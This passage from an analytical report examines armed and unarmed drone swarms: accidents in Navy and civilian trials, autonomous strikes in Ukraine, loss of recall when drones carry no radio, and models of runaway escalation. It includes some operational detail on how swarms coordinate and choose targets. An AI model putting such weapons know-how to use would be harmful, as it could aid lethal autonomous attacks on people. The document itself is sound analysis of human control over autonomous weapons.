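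This was a malfunction by the definitions used so far, because a mistaken command set it off. For the captain it was also a loss of recall, and an officer watching from the shore might well have thought that the drone had turned on him. The 80-metre rule probably explains the first part of the drone's behaviour, since a boat that must get away from everything will pull against its rope. The rule doesn't explain why the drone came back. A taut rope can swing a boat round, but Manson reports that the reasons remain unclear.

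The accounts also differ about the cause. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to Manson, safety investigators blamed the operator's slip. Jeans (2025), in Reuters, quotes a source with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software.

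The accident resulted from both a person's mistake and a design that let one stray message unlock a boat under tow. The repairs suggest that the engineers also faulted the design. They added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. L3Harris said that the operator didn't work for the company.

### One drone boat lands on another

Weeks later, in another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two competing companies, BlackSea and Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says this was apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

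Unlike Winfield and Nembrini's wheeled robots, which went around a failed robot in their group, the moving boat didn't avoid the disabled one. According to Jeans's source, a mixture of software failures and human error caused this accident too. The Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause. It indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the vessels. L3Harris says it stands behind the safety of its product.

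The Navy armed the boats despite these failures. Manson writes that in 2025 the people behind Replicator weren't yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. In July 2026 a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, in which the Navy sank the old warship *Peleliu* off Hawaii. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) adds that operators can control the boats one at a time or as a swarm.

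### A light show turned by seven degrees

Civilian drone fleets usually aren't swarms in the strict sense, but they show what happens when many machines share a mistake, and investigators publish findings about their accidents. One of the clearest cases is a drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the errors in the order they occurred.

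The operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram. A few did not accept their launch data. The crew connected all 500 to the network about five minutes before the show, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults. But nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. The drones took off in uneven layers, and some collided when they moved to form their first picture. One flew into the audience and seriously injured a child.

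The drones had a virtual fence that should have kept them away from people. According to the company's logs, the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. That brought the fence too close to the audience. The fence was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The pilot saw the collisions but judged it safer to let the show finish, because pausing it took several steps and the drones still flying would have had to descend through the others. Those drones landed without further trouble. About 48 of the 498 drones seem to have come down early, counting those that people recovered or believe sank in the lake.

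An armed swarm needs separate commands for "stop shooting" and "stop moving". Locking fifty warheads is simple because the drones can carry on flying as before, but halting fifty drones in crowded air may cause the collisions that the operator wants to prevent. Stopping a swarm may therefore not be simpler than steering it.

### Too many cars asking for help

Robotaxis are even less like a swarm, since each car has its own passengers and destination. But the cars in a fleet run the same software and depend on the same staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve them in person.

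Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo says they handled 7,000 such lights successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Occasionally, though, a car sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. Smart Cities Dive reports that so many cars did this during the blackout that Waymo's staff couldn't keep up.

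The arithmetic is the same as for operators approving attacks. If each check takes 30 seconds, one person can answer 20 cars in ten minutes, but answering 1,000 in that time would take 50 people. Operators can be overwhelmed even when every car works properly, and a test with a few cars wouldn't reveal the problem.

Waymo's failure caused traffic jams because the cars waited for an answer. If designers made the drones in an armed swarm wait too, a shortage of staff would leave them circling. If they instead let each drone attack when no answer came within a minute, the same shortage would lead to a series of attacks nobody had approved.

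### Failures in 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers to help, according to *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin, 2026). A traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 cars were affected. Police blamed a "system failure" but had not yet established its cause.

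South Korea's defence ministry held its first public drone technology show at a training ground in Pocheon. A jet-powered drone fell straight after take-off, an attack drone crashed, and a missile launched from a drone missed its target. All this equipment had reportedly worked in rehearsal. Officials suspected that the crowd had caused radio interference, according to Segye Ilbo's *사전연습 땐 멀쩡했는데…첨단드론 잇따라 추락, 실전에선 버틸까* (2026). Korean Air's drone swarm flew normally at the same event, which led some people to doubt that interference was the whole explanation. However, a successful demonstration doesn't prove that swarms resist jamming.

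### Ordinary faults, repeated many times

Nearly all these failures were malfunctions, and people had often caused them before the machines set off, by loading the wrong software, not sending a file or sending a command too early. That is fairly encouraging, because such mistakes have simple remedies that don't require a new theory of emergence. After Orlando, Sky Elements proposed more time for preparation, further training and a second person to check each step.

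The record gives more support to the fear of shared faults. Many of the thirty boats that were supposed to start idled together, and a hundred cars stopped in one city on one evening. Sharkey's premise that machines with the same software can fail in the same way at the same time is therefore sound. Whether such a failure kills many people or only leaves machines to be towed depends mainly on what the machines do when they fail. The boats in May idled. The unarmed GARC in June was already trying to follow a rule about distance when it capsized the towboat.

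There is little evidence that groups of robots develop new behaviour of their own. Waymo's overload resembles the emergent failures that Verbruggen and Hälterlein have in mind, since it arose from many cars together, but it only produced a queue. The drone boat that turned back towards its towboat is the most mysterious case, but it was a single boat reacting to a rope, and neither Manson nor the Navy describes it as coordinating with the other drones at the time.

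However, few of these tests gave a group much chance to invent new behavior, so their clean record can't establish that leaderless armed swarms are safe. Golden Horde used a playbook and only two to six bombs. The drones in Orlando followed paths that people had drawn. Perdix had no leader and more than a hundred drones, but it has the fewest published details about failures.

### What the missing totals hide

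A list of reported accidents doesn't give a failure rate unless somebody also counts all the tests and all the failures. Suppose a company runs 2,000 tests in a year and journalists discover five failures. The failure rate was 0.25% if those were the only ones, but 20% if there were 400 and journalists missed the rest. Anduril told Reuters that the crashes of its Altius drone were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the drone had flown for more than 2,000 hours. It didn't give the results of those flights, and Reuters couldn't determine how many had failed. Anduril may be right that its critics cherry-pick, but outsiders can't check that without the full results.

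The authorities responsible for safety on the water don't always know when tests are taking place. In July 2026, the US Coast Guard said it had found several operations with uncrewed vessels in and near major West Coast ports, and that nobody had coordinated them with the local port captains, according to Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026).

Public databases can't fill this gap, because they often rely on the same news stories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* covers the capsized towboat, but its description repeatedly uses the word "reportedly". Reuters learned of the July collision from videos and people familiar with the programme.

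Reporting of this kind also favours accidents that look dramatic, such as one boat flying over another. If twelve drones gathered over the wrong hill for a minute and then dispersed, nobody would be hurt and probably nobody would call a journalist, but that sort of event would show whether groups behave in ways their designers didn't expect. Federal investigators have already published much of the information needed to study such events for a Christmas light show. Armies could publish, for every trial, how many robots took part, how many did something unexpected and how long people needed to stop them.

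## Swarms in combat

Armies disclose even less about combat than about trials, so outsiders depend on manufacturers, unnamed officers and wreckage. This evidence suggests that the swarms used in war so far have had about eight drones at most, and that people have usually chosen the targets. Some recent Russian drones are worrying exceptions because they carry no radio, so nobody can call them back.

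### Libya, 2020

Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* describes Libya as the first potential use of a fully autonomous modern weapon. The claim goes back to a panel of experts that reported to the UN Security Council (2021) on breaches of the arms embargo. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that it classed as a lethal autonomous weapon. It wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to their operators.

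The panel attributed the attacks on the convoys to remotely piloted aircraft *or* autonomous weapons, so its account doesn't show that a Kargu-2 hit anyone. Even if one did, a person may have chosen the target over a link to the drone, although it could attack without one. In its account of the fighting, the panel doesn't say how many Kargu-2s were used, mention any deaths they caused or describe them coordinating. The account also draws partly on confidential military sources, which outsiders can't check. An autonomous weapon may have been used in combat in Libya, but the episode provides no evidence about swarms.

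### Gaza, 2021

In May 2021 an Israeli paratroop company used groups of drones to find rocket crews and other hidden targets in Gaza. In *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (Defense One, 2021), the drone-warfare researcher Zachary Kallenborn calls this the first use of a true swarm in combat. He thinks the number of drones was small, but the exact figure isn't public.

Each drone watched its own patch of land, according to a Times of Israel account carried by UAS Vision. When the drones detected a rocket or mortar launch, other aircraft or ground units attacked the source. The trade publication Defense Update reports more than 30 missions and says soldiers assessed the targets at the company's command post before striking. The drones therefore divided the search, and people decided what to attack. Kallenborn found no indication that the swarm chose whom to kill.

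It may not have been a swarm in the strict sense. If a planner assigned each drone a fixed area, and the others stayed in theirs when one dropped out, the drones weren't coordinating. How they communicated remains unclear, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* published in *The Straits Times*. Most of the account comes from Israeli officials who spoke to local media, and the army appears to have said nothing about swarming since.

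### One scout and two bombers

Ukraine is the first country known to use swarms routinely in combat. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2025, describes missions that use software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A typical group has one scout drone and two bombers. The operator gives them a zone to search, usually for a Russian trench, and a command to engage. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when. If one runs low on battery, the others adapt. Three people run the mission instead of nine.

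An officer told the *Journal* that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, nearly always with three drones. Other units had used as many as eight, and Swarmer had tested 25. The officer was anonymous and Swarmer sells the software, so neither is an ideal source. But the officer also described a failure in which the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. That makes his account somewhat more credible, since people who are only advertising a product tend to omit its failures.

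The timing of the operator's command to engage matters a great deal. The *Journal* describes an order to attack a position "when it is spotted", which an operator could give before anyone has seen the position. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort the mission. That would put a person in the loop, and Swarmer also says that a human makes the final decision. The same article reports that each bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs. Two bombers could then make 50 strikes, as many as the fifty single-charge drones in the earlier calculation, so using few drones doesn't guarantee little harm.

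Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, leaves fewer decisions to the drones. They find their own way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A National Guard operator told *The Economist* that Pasika was highly effective at stopping massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast for drones flown one at a time. Neither he nor the company said how many drones were in a group or how many mistakes the system had made.

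Ukrainian drone groups were still small in late 2026. In August, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that a unit called Lasar's Group had one pilot running five bombers. In November, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) described groups of cargo drones that fly to an area without GPS, on routes calculated by software. The operator then takes manual control of each drone for the final minutes. Swarmer told Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, that its goal was to replace all drone operators, but Kryzhanivska found that nobody would predict when that would happen.

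Much larger attacks have taken place, but they weren't necessarily swarms. Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones over a narrow front on 13 March 2026. *The Economist* suggests that swarms may have played a role, but 400 individually piloted drones would look much the same to Russian soldiers on the ground.

### The V2U and its coloured wings

Russia's V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an onboard computer that picks out targets from its camera images. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that six or seven can fly in formation. If air defences hit one, the rest take evasive action and then regroup. They don't seem to need continuous radio contact. Their cameras may instead recognise coloured markings on one another's wings, though CSIS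 says it inferred this from pictures and can't confirm it.

*The Economist* describes the colours as a queue. Suppose four drones, red, orange, yellow and green, approach four targets ranked by importance: a radar, a missile launcher, a fuel tanker and a lorry. Red takes the radar, orange the launcher, yellow the tanker and green the lorry. If orange sees red miss, it attacks the radar instead, without any radio message.

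The method can fail if a drone loses sight of the one ahead. If smoke hides red, orange may act as if it were first in the queue and attack the radar. Yellow, still following orange, then switches to the launcher, and green switches to the tanker. Two drones now attack the radar and none attacks the lorry. In a queue of *n* drones, a break just behind drone *k* can send all *n − k* drones behind it to the wrong target. With seven drones and a break behind the first, six may attack the wrong target.

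The V2U's exact rules are secret, so a real one might behave differently. But the example shows a group effect, in which one blocked view can redirect six drones that are working properly. The effect is limited, because the drones still attack targets on the same list with the same number of warheads.

Ukrainian sources disagree about whether the V2U works as a swarm. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of captured V2Us in June 2025, but Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said only that the drone "may have a swarm capability". A year later, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, said that Russia had not yet achieved swarming and that swarm software was "not combat proven yet", according to *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026).

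The disagreement is partly about definitions. Pavlenko counts only software that coordinates several drones to strike without an operator's involvement. That would exclude Swarmer's groups if a person orders each strike, but not the V2U as CSIS describes it, so the two accounts conflict on that drone. CSIS has the more detailed evidence, but its evidence for autonomous flight is stronger than its evidence for coordination. Investigators can check a captured drone for a radio, but they have only a few pictures from which to guess why seven drones flew in a circle.

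### Demonstrations in 2026

In August 2026 a Bloomberg reporter watched five quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, attack a tank on a farm in Maryland. Auterion, an American drone software company, had bought the tank for this purpose. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the reporter's article, the operator picked five spots on the tank in the lead drone's camera image, lifted a red safety cover and pressed a single button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another.

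Using one button for five drones transferred only limited control, because the operator had already chosen the tank and the five points of impact. The drones decided only how to get there. The evidence that the attack worked is good because a reporter was present, but the company chose the field, the weather and a tank that did not return fire. Auterion's chief executive says that drones with its technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but there they attack individually.

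In a test for the Pentagon's Swarm Forge competition in June, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, but human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota pickups in a desert. The official, who spoke anonymously, didn't say how many drones were involved or how many wrong targets they proposed.

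Human approval clearly worked in this case. The case is also a warning about drones that operate without it, because the software was wrong about both the type of vehicle and the boundary. A warhead lock tied to the area's boundary would have protected those pickups, but not an identical pickup parked inside it.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target and successfully bombed it, within geographical limits set by a map that a person had drawn. Only one drone was involved, so this demonstrated autonomy but not swarming.

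The largest recent demonstration was Chinese. In January, state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, with software that lets them plan their own flight paths when jammed, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. State television is not an impartial source, and planning a path around a jammer requires much less autonomy than choosing whom to attack.

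### How jamming moves the last human decision

A pilot with a good radio link can change course until the last second, but if jamming is likely to cut the link near the target, the pilot has to choose the target sooner and let software finish the attack. KJZZ's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

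If the link is likely to fail earlier still, or the army wants no signal that could reveal the operator's position, the last human decision has to come before launch, when the operator may not be able to see the target at all. The following table assumes an illustrative speed of 20 metres per second.

| Drone | What a person last chooses | Time from that choice to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio all the way | The exact point of impact | About a second |
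| Auterion's demonstration, 200 m from the tank | Five points on one tank | 10 seconds |
| Target lock at 500 m | One particular target | 25 seconds |
| Drone without a radio, sent 14 km | A place, and a type of object to attack | Nearly 12 minutes |
| Drone without a radio, sent 100 km | A route or area, and types of object to attack | About 83 minutes |

The time grows, but the change in what the person chooses is more important. In the first three rows, somebody has looked at the target, but in the last two, somebody has only approved a description of a target.

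On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones without radio links flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 14 kilometres from the front. One drone's software picked the final target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported the investigation in the *New York Times*.

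The evidence here is better than in almost any other case, because the computers weren't encrypted and Ukrainian specialists could see what the drones had been trained to attack, though those specialists work for one side in the war. Accounts differ on how much the operators had decided. The Insider reports that they directed the drone at a specific petrol station, while the *Hindustan Times* reports that they sent it to an area without designating a target. Both can be true if the operators chose the station and left the software to choose what to hit there. Nobody has shown that the six drones coordinated, so they may have been launched together and run the same software without communicating.

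It may not have been the first such killing, though the claim of an earlier one rests on one man's account. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian developer, told *New Scientist* that drones without operators might have killed people in a trial about two years earlier, according to the Ukrainian site Holovne v Ukraini (2026).

Russia has also used the opposite method. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Real-Time Guided Drones Destroy Home of Ukrainian EW Expert Flash* describes long-range Shahed drones that relay one another's radio signals. If Ukraine shoots one down, the signal takes another route, and an operator in Russia can keep steering the rest. The operator can also still recall the drones. But the same network let an operator aim at the house of Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, so better human control does not protect the people an operator chooses to target.

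### After the link is lost

A drone's behaviour after it loses its link to the operator depends on how it was designed. CSIS reports that Russia's cheap Molniya drone normally continues its attack if the link fails after the operator has locked on to a target. Its software follows whatever stands out by its contrast and movement, and does not identify whether that is a tank or a tractor. The operator makes that judgement before locking on, and once the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack if a child climbs on to the vehicle.

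The V2U has changed more. The ones Ukraine captured in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, and an operator could fly them manually over a Ukrainian phone network. The ones captured in October and November had no modem or other link to the outside, so flying without contact is normal for them rather than an emergency.

Much less is public about what coordinated groups do. Swarmer's operators can abort a mission, but as far as the reporting shows, the company hasn't said publicly what its bombers do if the abort order never arrives. They might return, circle or finish the attack, and which they do matters more for human control than whether they can divide up a trench between them. News reports probably also exaggerate how often armed drones carry on after losing their signal, because drones that fly home are less likely to be reported.

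### Has any swarm escaped recall?

There seems to be no public record of an armed swarm that kept attacking after its operators tried to stop it. The nearest case is an attack on the Ukrainian village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, drawing on posts by Beskrestnov, describes seven V2U drones that formed a circle above the village and then reportedly dived at cars and people in the market. CSIS, apparently writing about the same attack, adds that the drones left their planned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians.

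If CSIS is right, the drones decided as a group to attack a place that nobody had chosen, which would be the best example so far of what the critics fear. But the earlier account doesn't mention a change of plan, and people watching from the ground couldn't have known what the plan was. V2Us still carried modems then, so an operator might have directed the attack. Even if the software chose the market, Russia had sent out drones designed to search for targets. Nobody has reported that their operators objected or ordered the drones back.

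The later V2Us and the Zaporizhzhia drones are clearer examples of loss of recall, but unusual ones, because their makers caused it by leaving out the radio. After launch, no officer could have stopped them, even if there had been a ceasefire, a mistake in the map or a crowd at the petrol station. Because these weapons can't receive orders, people who look only for swarms that disobey them will miss this kind of loss of control.

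### What the absence of cases proves

Suppose an army flies 300 independent swarm missions and no swarm escapes recall. By the same 3 ÷ n rule as for simulated missions, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an army flying 1,000 missions a month would lose control of about ten swarms monthly.

In the best-documented record, the Ukrainian officer's unit had used Swarmer's software a little over a hundred times, well short of 300. Even if every swarm had obeyed every order, the true rate of disobedience could still be about 3%. The officer didn't say that they had all obeyed, and a mission in which nobody tries to recall the swarm doesn't test whether recall works.

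Real missions aren't independent either. Ten flights on the same day, with the same software and against the same jammer, may provide little more evidence than one. If 300 missions came in 30 such batches, and each batch counted as a single trial, the upper limit would rise from 1% to nearly 10%.

Incomplete reporting weakens the record further. If outsiders heard about only one escape in five, hearing of none in 300 missions would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but secrecy in this war is substantial. Ukraine had carried out swarm attacks for much of a year before the *Journal* reported them. A swarm that strayed into a forest would look like a group of jammed drones, and a drone that hits something usually destroys much of the evidence. Ukraine has a reason to publicise Russian drones that attack civilians, but neither army has a reason to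 publicise its own failures.

The lack of known cases suggests that spectacular escapes are rare among the small groups in use. If armed swarms regularly turned on their own side, soldiers would probably have talked about it by now, given how much of this war people have filmed and posted online. But the lack of cases doesn't show that such escapes can't happen, or that recall works under heavy jamming.

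### Small swarms and large ones

Critics can also reply that today's swarms are too small to reveal the danger. Kallenborn wasn't much alarmed by the sophistication of the Gaza swarm, but he thinks no human could plausibly have meaningful control over a swarm of 1,000 drones or more. Like Sharkey, he also worries about one fault being repeated across a whole swarm.

The reply is strong for problems that depend on the number of drones. If every drone can affect every other, three drones have 3 pairs that can interact, eight have 28, and 25 have 300. Swarmer has designed its software for up to 690 drones, which would have 237,705 pairs. Its network had already overloaded at one stage, and *The Economist* reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because such networks are hard to enlarge. A rule for crossing traffic that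 works for three drones can fail with four, so a good record with three isn't enough to show that a swarm of 690 would work.

Tests of small swarms can provide useful evidence about target recognition and warhead cut-offs, but very little about congestion or chain reactions. A camera system that mistakes a civilian pickup for a military one makes the same error whether the drone flies alone or in a swarm, so engineers can find the fault with a single drone. They can also test one drone at a time to see whether its warhead locks when it loses radio contact.

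Today's short-range groups also provide little evidence about swarms that fly much farther or land and wait, because battery life would limit those swarms far less. No army is known to have used a large armed swarm of either kind in combat, so neither the critics' fears about them nor the manufacturers' assurances have been tested.

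## Opposing swarms and unintended escalation

There seems to be no public record of two armed swarms fighting each other. Some researchers fear that when this happens, the swarms could react to each other in a runaway escalation that starts a war or makes one worse, even if the software on each side works as intended. They call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. The evidence for this risk comes mostly from analogies and wargames.

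### Why neither side can test the combination

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two rivals in a severe political crisis, with swarms deployed close together. If one swarm seems to be attacking, the other's software has a fraction of a second to dodge or shoot back before it loses its drones. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden turn or a simple malfunction could be enough to start the shooting. Verbruggen warns that misperceptions about how an army is using a swarm can escalate a conflict, which could happen even if the swarm is unarmed.

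Each side can test its swarm against a guess at the enemy's software, but not against the actual software, which the enemy keeps secret. Scharre explains in a study for CNAS that secrecy makes sense for both sides, because an opponent who can predict a weapon's reactions can exploit them. If an army knew that a certain radar signal always made the enemy's drones attack, it could fake that signal next to something the enemy didn't want to hit. Sharing the software would allow joint testing but make the weapons easier to trick.

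The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised the government, gave a similar warning in 2021. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it listed untested interactions between autonomous weapons among the possible causes of unintended escalation, and added that faster warfare would leave less time to de-escalate. The commission opposed a ban on these weapons, so the concern is not limited to people who want one.

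Scharre called the prospect of a flash war "downright disastrous" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he still only asked whether machines could escalate a fight so quickly that people would struggle to control it. Altmann and Sauer are more confident about the danger, but they accept that the mechanism they describe requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

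### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

Suppose each side's software answers every attack with *k* times as many drones as it has just faced. Then

size of the *n*th answer = size of the first attack × *k*ⁿ

If each response is *k* times as large as the attack it answers, the exchange grows when *k* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. When *k* is 1.2, the tenth response is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as large as the first attack. When *k* is 0.8, it is about a tenth as large.

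At two seconds a step, 150 steps fit into the five minutes that a headquarters might need to review what is happening. With *k* at 1.2, the last response would be about 750 billion times the size of the first attack, an absurd figure, so something else would have to stop the exchange long before then. Even with *k* at 1.02, which would look like almost exact tit for tat, the 150th response would be nearly 20 times the size of the first attack.

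The two sides may have different multipliers, and the product of the two determines whether the fighting grows or dies out. If one side answers with 1.5 times what it received and the other with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the fighting by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and it dies out. If the second side's multiplier is 0.8 instead, each round multiplies the fighting by 1.2, and it grows. The first side's software is the same in both cases, so that side can't learn from testing it whether the fighting will grow.

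Two booksellers' pricing programs set off an unintended escalation on Amazon in 2011, described in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an early use of the phrase "flash war". For a textbook on fly genetics, one program always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other always charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268, which would take a $100 book to $23.6 million in about 52 rounds. The actual price passed $23.6 million before one of the sellers stepped in, which took weeks according to Altmann and Sauer. Nobody had bought the book at that price.

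### What stops the spiral

Unlike prices, drones run out. Suppose each side has 500 single-use drones, the first attack uses ten, and each step takes two seconds. The table compares three versions of this exchange.

| Version | Time of the last launch | Drones launched by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.2, no pause | 34 seconds, when both sides have run out | 1,000 |
| *k* = 1.2, but the software must wait for a person after ten seconds | 10 seconds | About 100 |
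| *k* = 0.8, no pause | About 20 seconds, when an answer is down to one drone | About 46 |

A finite supply of drones ends the spiral, but only when every drone has been used, long before the five-minute review is over. The forced pause saves about 900 drones. In this model, only one side has to pause, because the other side then has no new attack to respond to.

Real opponents may be harder to stop. Defense One compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both stopped but fears stopping alone. In its example, two countries' computer defences automatically hack back at each other, and the country that stops first leaves its networks exposed. A swarm commander would have the same fear, especially if the enemy's drones were still in the air.

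Distance also slows the exchange. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 40 metres in two seconds, so a two-second step is realistic only if the swarms are very close together or if the software responds to a launch as soon as it detects one. If the swarms are two kilometres apart and the software waits until drones arrive, each step takes at least 100 seconds. Only three steps fit into five minutes, and the third response is about 1.7 times as large as the first attack.

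If the software reacts to launches across the same two kilometres, all 1,000 drones are in the air after 34 seconds and the first ones arrive after 100 seconds. That leaves a person about a minute to call them back, which is enough time to send a recall order, if the drones can still receive it, but not enough for a careful review.

False alarms can sustain an exchange that would otherwise die out. Suppose *k* is 0.8, but at every two-second step the sensors report one attacking drone that isn't there. The responses then settle at four drones per step, because 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4, and use about 600 drones in five minutes. That rate of false alarms is extreme, but smoke and debris will probably make sensors less reliable once the fighting has started.

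The model can't give the probability of a flash war, because no outsider knows the value of *k* for any real weapon, and software doesn't have to follow a fixed multiplier. Designers could program a swarm to dodge and never shoot back, which would make *k* zero.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the official American report, as CNAS summarises it, the fall began when a program took 20 minutes to sell a huge order that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them almost immediately. The falling price scared off other buyers, which pushed it down further. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses, which were temporary, at about $1 trillion.

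It's less clear that the crash came from programs reacting to one another without deliberate manipulation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using his own algorithms to manipulate the market. A senior regulator said the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance in orders that helped to cause the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, and that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If manipulation did contribute, that is still a concern for armies, because their enemies would like to trigger a harmful reaction from their software.

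Markets have safeguards that war lacks. Circuit breakers suspend trading when prices move too fast, and regulators strengthened them after the crash. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at ridiculous prices. In war, as Scharre points out, there is no arbiter to call "time out", and nobody can cancel a strike that has killed people.

Circuit breakers also work partly because a false alarm does little harm. A handful trip on an average day, and more than 1,000 did on one day in August 2015. An army would hesitate to buy a swarm that paused so readily, since each pause could give the enemy a chance to destroy it.

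The flash crash analogy overstates the danger of escalation in one respect, because trading programs can buy and sell the same contract repeatedly, while a one-way attack drone can strike only once. The crash is good evidence that fast automated systems can make each other's reactions worse, but it is little evidence of how far two swarms would escalate.

### People as the circuit breaker

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The electronic system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly didn't work, and the operator trusted the software's classification and approved the shot, which killed the crew.

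The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, possibly from several radars close together. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired. The missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that plane.

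These two shootdowns were 18% of the war's 11 Patriot engagements. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A fault that rare can escape testing and still kill people in a large war.

Neither shootdown was a runaway interaction, because the pilots weren't firing at the Patriots. The first combined a malfunction with nominal control. A closer parallel occurred on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot, who had reason to feel threatened, fired at the battery, destroying the radar but killing nobody. The machine's mistake provoked an attack from its own side, but the exchange ended after one shot.

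Scharre argues that although people failed to stop either shootdown, they prevented something worse because they could halt the batteries afterwards. A fully autonomous Patriot, he says, might have kept shooting at friendly planes until it ran out of missiles. He seems right, but people needed time to step in. Nine days passed between the two shootdowns, and even then the army's precaution didn't prevent the second.

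In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have retaliated if he had passed on the alarm. But Altmann and Sauer note that long-range missiles took up to half an hour to arrive, which left time to reconsider. Two swarms facing each other at close range would leave hardly any time for this.

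### Wargames with automated forces

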